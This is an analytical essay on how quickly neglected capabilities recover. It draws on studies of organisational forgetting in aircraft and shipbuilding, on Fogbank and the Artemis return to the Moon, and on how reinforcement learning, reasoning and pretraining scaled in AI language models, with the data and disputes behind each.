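Unused capacity shows that a recovery is possible, but not how long it will take. Jet engines, for example, existed for years before record cars could use them. The speed of a recovery depends largely on whether other users have kept improving the inputs, whether the necessary skills and suppliers have survived the gap, how quickly new equipment can be designed and built, and whether somebody will fund the work.

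American carmakers met all four conditions in the 1980s. They kept improving engines to save fuel, never stopped building them, redesigned their vehicles every few years and found buyers for extra power once fuel became cheaper. Boom Supersonic has airline orders but no outside supplier for its engine.

### How a factory loses experience

The survival of skills is the hardest of the four conditions to observe. Economists have studied it in factories, where they can count hours of work. On the usual learning curve, labour per unit falls by a fixed percentage each time total past output doubles. Lockheed's L-1011 TriStar, a wide-body airliner, followed this pattern for only about half of its production.

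Benkard's *Learning and Forgetting* uses Lockheed's records of the labour that went into each aircraft between 1970 and 1984. The 112th took 226,000 hours, about a sixth as many as the first. Hours per aircraft then rose, although Lockheed kept building more. Demand for airliners was unstable, and annual production varied between 4 and 42. Hours per aircraft peaked when output recovered from the slump, which suggests that the company was training people again. If the rise had come from keeping idle workers on the payroll, hours should have peaked when output was lowest.

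A union contract made this worse by giving senior workers first claim on better jobs when Lockheed expanded and letting them take junior workers' jobs when it shrank. Filling one vacancy could move up to ten people into work they had to learn.

Benkard replaced total past output with a stock of experience, *E*, that shrinks every month:

*E* this month = *δ* × *E* last month + aircraft completed last month

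Benkard's best estimate of *δ* was 0.96, which means Lockheed lost 4% of its experience each month and would have kept 61% after a year without new production. His version of the learning curve left about 7% of the variation in labour unexplained, compared with more than a third for the usual one.

He also found that only about 70% of experience carried over to the L-1011-500, a version with a shorter fuselage. The first -500 needed about 25% more labour than a standard L-1011 would have. People who revive an old technology seldom make exactly the same product, so they can expect a similar loss on top of any forgetting.

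### The dispute over forgetting

Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple introduced this model in 1990, in a study of the American shipyards that built standardised cargo vessels called Liberty ships during the Second World War. They estimated that the yards lost 15–25% of their knowledge a month, according to a summary by the researcher César Hidalgo that the blogger kingcnut quotes in *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*. At those rates, a yard that stopped work would keep 3–14% of its knowledge after a year.

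Later research found much less forgetting. In *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, Thompson (2007) used original records from the National Archives and allowed for differences in what the yards were building. He concluded that forgetting "may well be zero". Hidalgo describes Thompson's range as 3–6% a month, which would mean a loss of 31–52% over a year.

Some of the productivity gains credited to experience may have had other causes. In an earlier paper, *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (2001), Thompson showed that the estimated rate of learning changed once he included the yards' investment in equipment. The yards also raised productivity partly by building worse ships. A yard that is fast because of its cranes and welding machines can stop for a year without losing that speed, as long as somebody maintains them.

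Morris Kleiner, Jerry Nickelsburg and Adam Pilarski also challenged the L-1011 result, in research that Clement (2011) describes in *Is forgetting a problem?*. Nickelsburg and Pilarski had worked on the costs of a rival company's airliner, the MD-80. Costs of both aircraft rose slightly around strikes, then quickly returned to normal. A model that included strikes, parts shortages and the grounding of existing aircraft explained the MD-80's costs well, including their rise when orders picked up. The researchers had no data on parts shortages for the L-1011, so they used a substitute measure, and again found a smaller role for forgetting.

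Benkard tested and rejected a 1977 strike as an explanation, but he had very little data on materials, so parts shortages could account for some of what he called forgetting. Such shortages would still slow a recovery if suppliers could not keep up, even if the manufacturer's own workers remembered everything.

How much knowledge is lost during a gap in production also depends on where that knowledge is kept. Levitt, List and Syverson (2012), in *Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing*, followed nearly 200,000 cars through an assembly plant that had just adopted a new design and production process. Average defects started at about 70 per car and fell by more than 80% in eight weeks. A second shift started seven weeks after the first. Its workers had spent only a week watching, yet almost from the start they made fewer defects than the first shift. The plant had evidently built much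 of what it learned into its equipment and procedures. But it was running throughout, so newcomers had a working example to copy, which they wouldn't have in a closed factory.

In ambulance crews, individuals held more of the knowledge. David and Brachet (2011), in *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting*, tracked individual paramedics on ambulance calls to injured people in Mississippi from 1991 to 2005. They found that staff turnover caused twice as much forgetting as skill decay among those who stayed. Rehiring experienced people should therefore recover much of the loss after a short gap, but after several decades most of them will have retired or died.

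### What a gap does to cost

On a standard 20% learning curve, unit cost falls by a fifth each time experience (*E*) doubles, so cost is proportional to *E*^−0.32. If a share *s* of experience remains after a gap, the first unit after the gap costs *s*^−0.32 times as much as the last unit before it.

| Experience lost per year | Left after 5 years | Unit cost after 5 years | Left after 10 years | Unit cost after 10 years |
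|---|---|---|---|---|
| 39% (Benkard's estimate) | 9% | 2.2x | 0.7% | 4.8x |
| 31% (3% a month) | 16% | 1.8x | 2.6% | 3.2x |
| 5% (for illustration) | 77% | 1.1x | 60% | 1.2x |
| None | 100% | 1x | 100% | 1x |

The 4.8x figure is too high for a company like Lockheed. At its average output of about 20 aircraft a year, Benkard's formula implies that experience levels off at the equivalent of about 41 aircraft. On the standard curve, the first aircraft would cost only 3.3 times as much as one built with that experience. The company would be back at its starting point after about seven and a half years without production. A multiple above 3.3 would imply that it knew less than a beginner, which makes little sense.

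Experience also returns quickly if production quickly returns to its old rate. Suppose the same company stops production for five years and then completes aircraft at its old rate. It regains half its former experience in about 15 months, and its unit cost is then only 25% above the old level. Forgetting on this scale makes the first few units expensive, but it cannot by itself explain a delay of decades. It is a much bigger problem when customers want only a few units, or when nobody will pay for the expensive early ones.

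The learning curve may exaggerate the damage done by a gap in production. In 1936, T. P. Wright published the classic evidence that aircraft become cheaper as output grows, but he was careful not to call this a learning curve, as Thompson (2012) points out in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity*. Costs can also fall for other reasons, such as a company buying better machines, and those machines may outlast the gap.

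### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

Some skills, such as riding a bicycle, are hard to recover from documents because people cannot fully explain them in writing. In 1995 the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that nuclear weapons design depends on this kind of tacit knowledge. The designers they interviewed used judgement to decide how far to trust their computer models and whether a change to a tested design was small enough to be safe. They developed this judgement over years of working with experienced colleagues and comparing their predictions with real nuclear tests.

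MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that if nuclear weapons design stopped until the last experienced designers had gone, their successors would partly have to reinvent the bomb, even with the documents. The early history of nuclear weapons gives this some support. Soviet spies obtained details of the American design, and British scientists worked on the wartime project, yet both countries took longer than the Americans to build their first bomb. Britain and the Soviet Union also had less money and had suffered far more war damage, so missing know-how was only one possible reason for the delay.

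The United States later had trouble remaking a classified material code-named Fogbank, which is used in the W76, a warhead for submarine-launched missiles. The government stopped making it around the end of the 1980s, then needed more to refurbish old warheads. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, reported that officials had kept few records of the process and that almost all the experienced staff had retired or left. The government also had to build a new production plant. The problems delayed the refurbishment by about a year and added nearly $70 million to its cost.

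Engineers at first followed the old process and got a faulty product. Los Alamos National Laboratory later explained that the original raw material had contained an essential impurity, which modern purification removed. The original workers had not known that the impurity mattered, so even interviewing all of them might not have solved the problem. Scientists had to analyse the material again, and came to understand it better than the people who first made it.

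### Returning to the Moon

The last Apollo crew landed on the Moon in December 1972. No one went back until April 2026, when Artemis II took four astronauts around it without landing. They travelled farther from Earth than any earlier crew, according to Next Wave Wire's *NASA Alters Course in Moon Push* (2026).

Artemis took about twice as long as Apollo to send astronauts around the Moon. President Kennedy proposed a Moon landing in May 1961, astronauts orbited the Moon in December 1968, and the first landing followed in July 1969. Congress ordered the Artemis rocket, the Space Launch System (SLS), in 2010, and Artemis II carried a crew around the Moon more than 15 years later. NASA had chosen a builder for the crew's capsule, Orion, even earlier, in 2006, under a programme that the government later cancelled.

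NASA's inspector general estimated in 2021 that the agency would spend $93 billion on the Artemis effort between 2012 and 2025. Next Wave Wire reports later figures from the same office for the lunar landers alone, with $6.9 billion committed so far and $18.3 billion forecast by fiscal 2030.

Some inputs were much better than in 1972. Other industries had greatly improved computers and electronics. The Space Shuttle, which flew until 2011, had kept the makers of large hydrogen engines and solid-fuel boosters in business, and SLS uses both. Orion's heat shield, however, uses an updated version of Apollo's material, and pieces broke off unexpectedly when an uncrewed Orion returned from the Moon in 2022.

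Nobody else had needed a crewed lunar lander, so NASA had to start again. It hired SpaceX in 2021 with a target of 2024, which many people thought unrealistic, according to *NASA Shares Early Planning for Artemis III* (2026). NASA wanted a second lander as a backup, but Congress did not provide enough money at first, and Blue Origin did not get a contract until 2023. *When will SpaceX and Blue Origin fly to the moon?* (2026) reports that in October 2026 both companies still had more than a dozen tests and other milestones ahead. Axiom Space is developing new spacesuits, and NASA (2026) announced that the company would also make a simpler suit, weighing about half as much, to speed up the first moonwalks.

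Forgetting explains only part of this delay. NASA now wants a permanent base near the lunar south pole, and both landers rely on transferring very cold fuel between spacecraft in orbit, which Apollo never did. The agency could have chosen a smaller lander closer to Apollo's, but that would still have required new suppliers and tests.

The long intervals between flights also make experience hard to keep. SLS first flew in November 2022 and did not fly again for almost three and a half years. At Benkard's rate, an organisation would keep only about 19% of its experience over such a gap. A launch team is very different from an aircraft factory, but NASA's managers have a similar concern. A hydrogen leak and then a helium flow problem interrupted preparations for Artemis II in February 2026, according to Discover Magazine's *Major Changes to NASA’s Artemis III and Artemis IV Missions* (2026).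 That month NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, announced a standard rocket configuration and more frequent flights. Benkard's results support both changes. He calculated that building a single version of the L-1011 at 40 a year instead of 20 would have cut average labour by 13%.

Isaacman also changed Artemis III from the first landing to a 2027 test of the landers in Earth orbit. The landing is now planned for Artemis IV in 2028. In MeriTalk's *NASA Targets Artemis III Launch Next Year* (2026), senior NASA official Lori Glaze said the agency was "trying to bring back that capability".

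Parts of a neglected capability can be rebuilt quickly. NASA reported in October 2026 that its own engineers had redesigned, built and tested a critical fuel-line component in five months, for about a tenth of an outside supplier's estimate. The programme's manager, Jeremy Parsons, presented this as an example of NASA rebuilding skills it had been outsourcing.

Money was probably the largest obstacle. NASA received more than 4% of federal spending at its peak in 1966, and receives less than half a percent today. Once the United States had beaten the Soviet Union to the Moon, few politicians wanted to pay for more landings. Competition with China, which plans to land astronauts there by 2030, has now revived political interest.

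### When newcomers overtake the old experts

An organisation with no experience of the old technology may do better than the one that lost it. SpaceX and Blue Origin did not exist during Apollo, yet NASA now depends on them to reach the lunar surface. China has never sent anyone to the Moon, but Next Wave Wire reports that analysts consider its 2030 landing goal achievable, although its rocket, spacecraft, lander and spacesuits all still have to work. If Chinese astronauts land before Americans return, it will be hard to argue that experience from Apollo gave the United States a lasting advantage.

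Newcomers can use modern computers, machine tools and materials that other industries have paid to develop. They can also choose one that suits those tools, without having to discover why each detail of the old design worked. The results so far are mixed. SpaceX missed its 2024 target by years, and neither company has landed a person on the Moon.

Frequent testing helps newcomers make up for their lack of experience. By May 2026, SpaceX had flown 11 tests of Starship, the rocket and spacecraft on which its lander is based, with varying success. It could change the design after each flight. American nuclear weapons designers have not been able to learn this way since the last US nuclear test in 1992.

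## What happened when AI developers turned to reinforcement learning and longer reasoning?

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a language model that works through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) placed it in the 89th percentile on programming-contest questions and among the top 500 American students on the AIME, a qualifying exam for the US Mathematical Olympiad. GPT-4o, which OpenAI probably built o1 from, did far worse on hard maths and science questions. Yet o1 did not need much more training compute, according to *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI.

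The improvement came from scaling up inference compute and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, neither of which developers had scaled much in language models before. From 2018 to 2023 they had concentrated on pretraining, which OpenAI increased about a million-fold between GPT-1 and GPT-4, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). Unlike American horsepower, inference compute and reinforcement learning had no earlier trend to return to. But spending on reinforcement learning started so low that developers could multiply it many times before it added much to the cost of training.

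### How a model learns to reason at length

The model writes several attempts at each problem, including its reasoning. A program scores each attempt 1 if the final answer is right or the code passes its tests, and 0 if not. Training then makes the model more likely to produce the text of attempts that scored above average and less likely to produce the text of those that scored below.

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, had the model make 16 attempts at each problem. Before any rescaling, an attempt's "advantage" is its reward minus the average reward for that problem:

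advantageᵢ = rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r₁₆)

If four of the 16 attempts are right, the average reward is 0.25, so each right attempt has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one has −0.25. Developers don't have to write example solutions or decide how long the reasoning should be. If checking a calculation or trying a second method leads to more right answers, training reinforces the habit, and the reasoning tends to get longer.

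When all 16 attempts are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The model must therefore already solve a problem occasionally to learn from it. If it has a 15.6% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it has a 93% chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts. If the chance per attempt is 0.1%, that falls to less than 2%. Reinforcement learning would therefore have achieved much less with the weak models of a few years earlier. Khatri and colleagues also found that a larger model overtook a smaller one while using a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. Much of the latent capacity that developers used in 2024 probably came from their continued spending on pretraining.

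The Chinese company DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, an experimental reasoning model, with reinforcement learning. This raised the model's AIME score from 15.6% to 71.0%, according to *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025). Majority voting, which takes the most common answer from many attempts, raised the score to 86.7%.

Estimates differ on how much compute DeepSeek used for reinforcement learning. Khatri and colleagues, citing DeepSeek's account, put R1-Zero's reinforcement learning at 100,000 hours on one AI chip, or 3.75% of the compute used for pretraining. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* estimated about 20% for R1, the finished model, at a cost of about $1 million. The first figure has the better source, but R1 needed further training after R1-Zero. At the $2 an hour that Epoch AI assumes for a chip, 100,000 hours would cost $200,000.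 Either sum is small compared with the tens of millions of dollars that leading companies often spend on pretraining a model, according to Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models*.

### Buying accuracy with inference compute

Researchers had measured the value of extra thinking time in board games before it became important in language models. For *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 versions of AlphaZero to play Hex, in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. AlphaZero examines possible sequences of moves before it plays, and Jones varied the size of this search from 1 position to 512.

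On a nine-by-nine board, a player trained with ten times as much compute could be just as strong with about one-fifteenth as much compute during play. A less trained player could likewise make up the difference by searching more, until further search stopped helping. Jones had expected compute during play to be much cheaper than training, and was surprised that one could replace the other so easily. He suggested that a search has to find a good move in only one position, whereas training has to prepare the system for every position.

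A language model searches by writing more reasoning, which uses more inference compute. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord took measurements from the charts OpenAI published with o1. A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised o1's AIME score from roughly 20% to 80%, while the same increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it from about 33% to 66%.

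The two inputs also depend on each other. Ord compared Anthropic's first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with the ordinary model it was probably derived from. When both wrote answers of the same length, the reasoning model was only slightly better. Most of its advantage came from its ability to make good use of about 30 times as much text. By Ord's rough estimate, the first round of reinforcement learning added only about 1% to training costs, while the best results could cost 30 times as much per answer. Customers therefore paid for much of the improvement each time they used the model.

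### Why the growth is fast and then slows

Suppose a training stage takes 1% of a developer's compute budget. The developer increases it tenfold every four months, or 1,000-fold a year, while the whole budget grows fivefold a year. The stage gains on the budget by a factor of 200 a year, so it closes the hundredfold gap in about ten months. More generally, if the stage starts with a share *s* of the budget, the time in years is:

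*t* = ln(1/*s*) / ln(*g*ₛ/*g*ₜ)

Here *g*ₛ and *g*ₜ are the yearly growth factors of the stage and the total budget.

| Starting share of the budget | Months until the stage equals the whole budget | Growth of the stage by then |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 15.6 | about 8,200x |
| 1% | 10.4 | about 400x |
| 3.75% | 7.4 | about 72x |
| 20% | 3.6 | about 8x |

A tenfold error in the starting share changes the date by only about five months. The actual limit comes sooner, because pretraining also needs compute. A stage that starts at 1% of the budget and stops at half reaches that point in about nine months.

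After that, compute for the reinforcement learning stage can grow only as fast as total compute, so its growth falls from 1,000-fold to fivefold a year. If test scores rise by the same amount with every tenfold increase in compute, the stage's contribution falls from three such gains a year to 0.7. This slowdown would happen even if reinforcement learning worked as well as ever.

The same arithmetic limits how large a jump can be. Raising a stage from 1% of the budget to all of it overnight would multiply its compute by 100, which is 2.9 years of growth at fivefold a year. Even starting from 0.01%, the jump would equal 5.7 years of growth. Both jumps are below AI Impacts' ten-year threshold for a discontinuity.

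Epoch AI's 2025 analysis reached a similar forecast from real models. OpenAI released o3 four months after o1 and said it had used ten times as much training compute, a figure that almost certainly refers to reinforcement learning. Epoch AI assumed that total training compute was growing fourfold a year, slightly slower than in the illustration. It expected reinforcement learning compute to catch up within a year or so if the rapid increases continued.

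OpenAI had not published absolute amounts, so Epoch AI used DeepSeek's R1 as a rough guide. It estimated about 6 × 10²³ FLOP for R1, compared with more than 10²⁶ for the largest training runs. Tenfold growth every four months would close that gap in about 11 months. If each tenfold increase took three or five months instead, closing the gap would take eight or 15 months.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had described the same opportunity in January 2025. He wrote that spending $1 million instead of $0.1 million on this stage was enough to produce huge gains, and called the moment a "crossover point". Epoch AI, however, warned that developers might run out of suitable problems, that the gains might not extend far beyond maths and programming, and that experiments could cost much more than the final training run.

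Developers may have neared the limit within months. In July 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI presented a chart suggesting that it had used as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as on pretraining. In the data behind Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, this is the top of a range that starts at 10%. In November Ord judged that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not quite reached equality but were probably close. These estimates are uncertain because companies rarely publish how they divide their compute.

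### The capabilities index before and after 2024

Most AI tests become too easy within a few years, so no single test covers the whole period. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method for combining many tests, which estimates each model's ability and each test's difficulty on one scale. Epoch AI uses this method for its Epoch Capabilities Index, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

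Epoch AI fitted two connected straight lines to the best score to date, using models released from December 2021 to December 2025. The lines meet on 8 April 2024, where growth rises from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. Epoch AI calls this a 90% acceleration, though the two rates imply 85%. The 90% confidence interval for the speed-up runs from 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold.

The timing makes it hard to credit o1. The confidence interval for the turning point runs from March 2023 to 19 August 2024, and OpenAI announced o1 in September. The method may explain part of the mismatch, because it required the two lines to meet, so a sudden rise in September could appear as a gradual one that started earlier. The data also date Gemini 1.5 Pro's score of 132.3 to May 2024. In later data from Epoch AI, the May version scores 127.2 and only the September version reaches 132.7. Moving that score to September would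 probably make the turning point later.

A later analysis, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), allowed for a sudden jump in the trend line. It compared how well eight kinds of curve predicted results not used to fit them. Separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models did best across three of the four measures. The line for reasoning models jumped immediately, then rose two to three times as fast as the other. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well. In data that Epoch AI collected on 1 September 2026, the best reasoning models had gained 14 points a year, compared with 6 for the earlier line of non-reasoning models.

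### How much of the acceleration came from reasoning?

Non-reasoning models also improved faster in 2024. Their best score rose from 127.6 points in April 2024 to 137.6 in February 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-4.5. That is about 11 points a year, nearly twice their average rate since GPT-4. Over the same ten months, the best score of any model rose by 15 points, to o1's 142.7. Without reasoning models it would have risen by ten, so on this crude comparison reasoning models account for about a third of the rise.

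A third may be too low. Epoch AI suspects that xAI trained the non-reasoning version of Grok 3 on the output of reasoning models, because it scored so well on the AIME. If other developers did the same, some of the progress of non-reasoning models also came from reinforcement learning.

DeepSeek provides a cleaner comparison, because it built R1 on its existing model V3. V3 scored 133.1 when it came out in December 2024, and R1 scored 139.7 less than four weeks later. The gain of 6.6 points is about a year of progress at the rate of non-reasoning models. Both reinforcement learning and longer answers contributed to it, and the index cannot separate their effects.

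Epoch AI counts every new model after February 2025 as a reasoning model, so there are no new non-reasoning models to compare them with. In the same months, developers also changed the amount of reinforcement learning, the length of the reasoning and the compute allowed for each answer, among other things. Reasoning training, broadly defined, probably explains much of the faster growth, but nobody outside the companies can say exactly how much.

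The acceleration may also be narrower than the index suggests. The three measures on which progress sped up focus heavily on maths and programming, where programs can check answers and developers have concentrated their training. Epoch AI found no acceleration on the fourth, WeirdML V2, which gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change.

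### One jump or several quick steps?

Epoch AI's scores and release dates show two large steps in late 2024, followed by smaller ones. The table leaves out some minor records.

| Release date | Model | Index score | Gain since the row above | Days since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130.0 | n/a | n/a |
| 12 September 2024 | o1-mini | 136.6 | 6.6 | 84 |
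| 17 December 2024 | o1 | 142.7 | 6.0 | 96 |
| 31 March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 144.6 | 2.0 | 104 |
| 16 April 2025 | o3 | 147.1 | 2.4 | 16 |
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150.0 | 2.9 | 113 |
| 18 November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 153.1 | 3.1 | 103 |
| 5 March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 158.6 | 5.5 | 107 |
| 9 June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 3.9 | 96 |

At the old trend of 6 points a year, o1-mini's gain equals 1.1 years of progress. Subtracting the 84 days since the previous record leaves a discontinuity of about ten months. The full o1 adds another nine months, so together they put the index a little over a year and a half ahead of the trend.

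o1-mini's gain would look much larger if it were compared only with the year after GPT-4's release. GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), and the best score rose by only 0.3 points between that model's release and the end of February 2024. At that rate, o1-mini's gain equals about 20 years of progress. But the slow period had ended before o1-mini, as the best score rose by another 3.5 points before the end of June.

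Release dates also make the change look more sudden than it was inside OpenAI, which had reportedly been working on reasoning models since 2023. The company's charts show scores climbing steadily as it added compute. A user who switched from GPT-4o to o1 got many small improvements at once.

The later steps formed a faster trend instead of just returning the index to an earlier one. Grace found the same pattern after many historical jumps. In this case, developers were adding a new source of progress while they continued to improve the old ones.

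### The dispute over returns

In his November 2025 paper, Ord argued that the period when reinforcement learning was cheap to scale up was nearly over. OpenAI's charts suggest that a model needs 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to gain what it would get from 100 times as much inference compute. A later chart fits this estimate, with scores rising from about 26% to 88% as reinforcement learning grew 10,000-fold across o1 and o3. Early increases added little to the total cost of training. If o1's reinforcement learning added 1% to the cost of pretraining and o3's added 10%, the tenfold increase between them raised the total by only about 9%. Once reinforcement learning costs as much as pretraining, another tenfold increase makes the whole training run 5.5 times as expensive.

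Ord also suggested that the returns were poor because a right-or-wrong mark at the end of a long answer carries at most one bit of information, whereas pretraining gives a model something to learn from at every word. In an earlier essay, published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, he estimated that reinforcement learning cuts the information a model can learn from each hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

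Ord's most dramatic figure is less secure. He calculated that reinforcement learning would have to grow a million-fold to match the jump from one GPT generation to the next, which took 100 times as much pretraining. This assumes that 100 times as much training is worth 1,000 times as much inference, and Ord cites Jones among his sources. But Jones's ratio, 15 times as much inference for every tenfold increase in training, gives about 225. Doubling the orders of magnitude, as Ord does, then gives a factor of about 50,000. Changing this one assumption therefore cuts the estimate by a factor of 20, though the increase is still huge and Jones's results, which come from Hex, may not apply to language models at all.

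Khatri and colleagues tested the returns directly, in experiments that took more than 400,000 chip-hours. They found that the share of problems a model solves follows an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting score, C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute needed for half of the possible gain, and B controls how steep the curve is. With B at 2, close to the value for their best method, a model makes 80% of its possible gain by twice C_mid, 94% by four times and 98% by eight times. In their longest run, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 chip-hours accurately predicted the scores over the next 50,000.

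The ceiling depended on the method. In one experiment, more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised it from 52% to 61%. Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens (word fragments) instead of 14,000 slowed its early progress but raised the ceiling. Using a larger model also raised the ceiling. Khatri and colleagues trained their models repeatedly on the same roughly 50,000 maths problems, so the flattening may partly reflect a lack of new material. A developer who keeps adding harder problems and starting from better models could move to a new curve before the old one levels off.

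Research from 2026 makes an early ceiling look less likely. According to *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), the plateau usually appears only at a late stage that most training runs never reach. Meta and several other groups have used a simpler rule, in which each multiplication of compute adds a fixed amount to the score. Both this rule and the S-curve fitted the measured results very well. Predictions for maths held up when compute doubled, but those for coding and planning were less reliable. Doubling is a modest test of an argument about 10,000-fold increases, and the simpler rule is consistent with Ord's view that further gains require ever more compute.

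Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) challenged Ord more directly. His estimate depends on slopes read from a few points on OpenAI's charts, and developers have probably improved their methods since. In Khatri and colleagues' data, the best method improved performance more than twice as fast as a common older one, though with far less compute than o1 used. If OpenAI doubled its slope, a hundredfold increase in compute would improve performance as much in reinforcement learning as in inference, eliminating the gap Ord estimated.

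Epoch AI also expects the cost of long answers to fall. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote 43 million tokens in April 2025 to solve about 27% of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult maths problems. GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to match that score in December, at roughly a third of the cost. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the price of a given level of capability falls five- to tenfold a year. At that pace, a thirtyfold increase in the cost of an answer would disappear in about 18 to 25 months. The most capable new models would still be expensive when they came out, and Ord was mainly concerned with that cost.

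The index's rise had not slowed by June 2026. It gained about 15 points a year both from o1-mini to GPT-5 and from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5. Ord had allowed for another jump or two after GPT-5, so this does not refute him. Developers may still have had room to increase reinforcement learning. Or better methods, stronger pretrained models and more inference compute may have made up for slower growth in reinforcement learning.

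## Is there unused capacity in model size and pretraining?

Before 2022, AI developers neglected training data. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and learned from 300 billion tokens. Two years later MT-NLG, the largest model of the same basic design, had 530 billion parameters but learned from only 270 billion tokens.

Developers were following advice that Jared Kaplan and colleagues had published in 2020, which was to respond to a tenfold increase in compute by making the model 5.5 times larger but using only 1.8 times as much text. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues tested this advice by training more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text. They found that developers should increase model size and the amount of text in equal proportion.

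The best ratio was about 20 tokens of training text per parameter, while GPT-3 had fewer than two. Pretraining compute is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens, so to keep the best ratio with ten times the compute, a developer should use about 3.2 times as many parameters and tokens.

The two teams disagreed partly because of the learning rate, a setting that controls how much each batch of text changes the model. Developers normally lower this rate gradually during training, and a model predicts best once the rate has fallen far enough. Kaplan's team used the same schedule for every model and took some scores partway through, which made short training runs look less effective than they could be. Most of the team's models were also much smaller than those Hoffmann's team used.

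To check their result, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, an earlier model from their laboratory, DeepMind. They gave Chinchilla 70 billion parameters instead of 280 billion and trained it on 1.4 trillion tokens instead of 300 billion. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, compared with Gopher's 60.0%. Professional-level forecasters had expected the best model to reach only 63.4% by June 2023, more than a year later.

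### How much capacity was hidden?

Hoffmann and colleagues also fitted an equation for a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 1.69 is the unpredictability of text, which no model can remove. The second term shrinks with more parameters and the third with more training tokens. These two terms are 0.05 and 0.25 for Gopher, so it had far more to gain from extra text than from extra parameters. They are 0.08 and 0.16 for Chinchilla.

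By this equation, a model with 35 billion parameters trained on 700 billion tokens would have matched Gopher with a quarter of the compute. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) tried to replicate the equation, criticised its confidence intervals and produced new constants. With the new constants, the reduction in compute is about 2.4-fold instead of fourfold. Since training compute grows about fivefold a year, the unused capacity equalled roughly six to ten months of growth.

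DeepMind could use that capacity at once because it already had the text. It trained Chinchilla on the same collection as Gopher, with the sources mixed in different proportions. Users didn't have to give anything up either, since a model a quarter of the size costs less to run. By contrast, carmakers in the 1970s could save fuel quickly only by selling lighter, less powerful cars.

### Why models shrank after GPT-4

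Hoffmann's result was one reason developers began to neglect model size. Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, put GPT-4 at about 1.8 trillion parameters, ten times as many as GPT-3. He estimated that GPT-4o, released in 2024, had only about 200 billion and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 400 billion. The companies had not published these numbers, so Erdil inferred them mainly from speed and price. OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for the original GPT-4 but $10 for GPT-4o, which also generated text much faster. He warned that his figure for GPT-4o could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

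Demand was another reason. Developers pay for training once but pay to run the model for every answer, and after ChatGPT they had far more users than expected. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the rule of 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget. The rule ignores the cost of running the model, so a developer with many users can save money by training a smaller model on much more text than it recommends. Developers also used large models to teach smaller ones, a method called distillation.

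Erdil's other two reasons were long reasoning and synthetic data. A model that writes thousands of words of reasoning before it answers has to do so quickly and cheaply, which favours small models. Synthetic data, which one model generates to train another, lets developers use more compute per training token without making the new model larger.

All of these were choices, so model size was a neglected metric in these years. Training compute was partly neglected too. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times its training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025).

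### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, was the main exception. It used about ten times as much pretraining compute as GPT-4, according to tmychow's *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*. To see whether the extra compute had helped, tmychow compared GPT-4.5 with eight Llama 3 models that Meta had released within eight months. These ranged from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and probably used similar methods, so the differences between them came mostly from compute. GPT-4.5 performed at least as well as expected from their trend.

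GPT-4.5 was still a commercial disappointment. OpenAI's o1 had already scored five points higher than it on Epoch AI's capabilities index. GPT-4.5 also cost 15 times as much as GPT-4o per input token and ten times per output token, according to Lockwood's *GPT 4.5*. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, said in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that he believed OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic.

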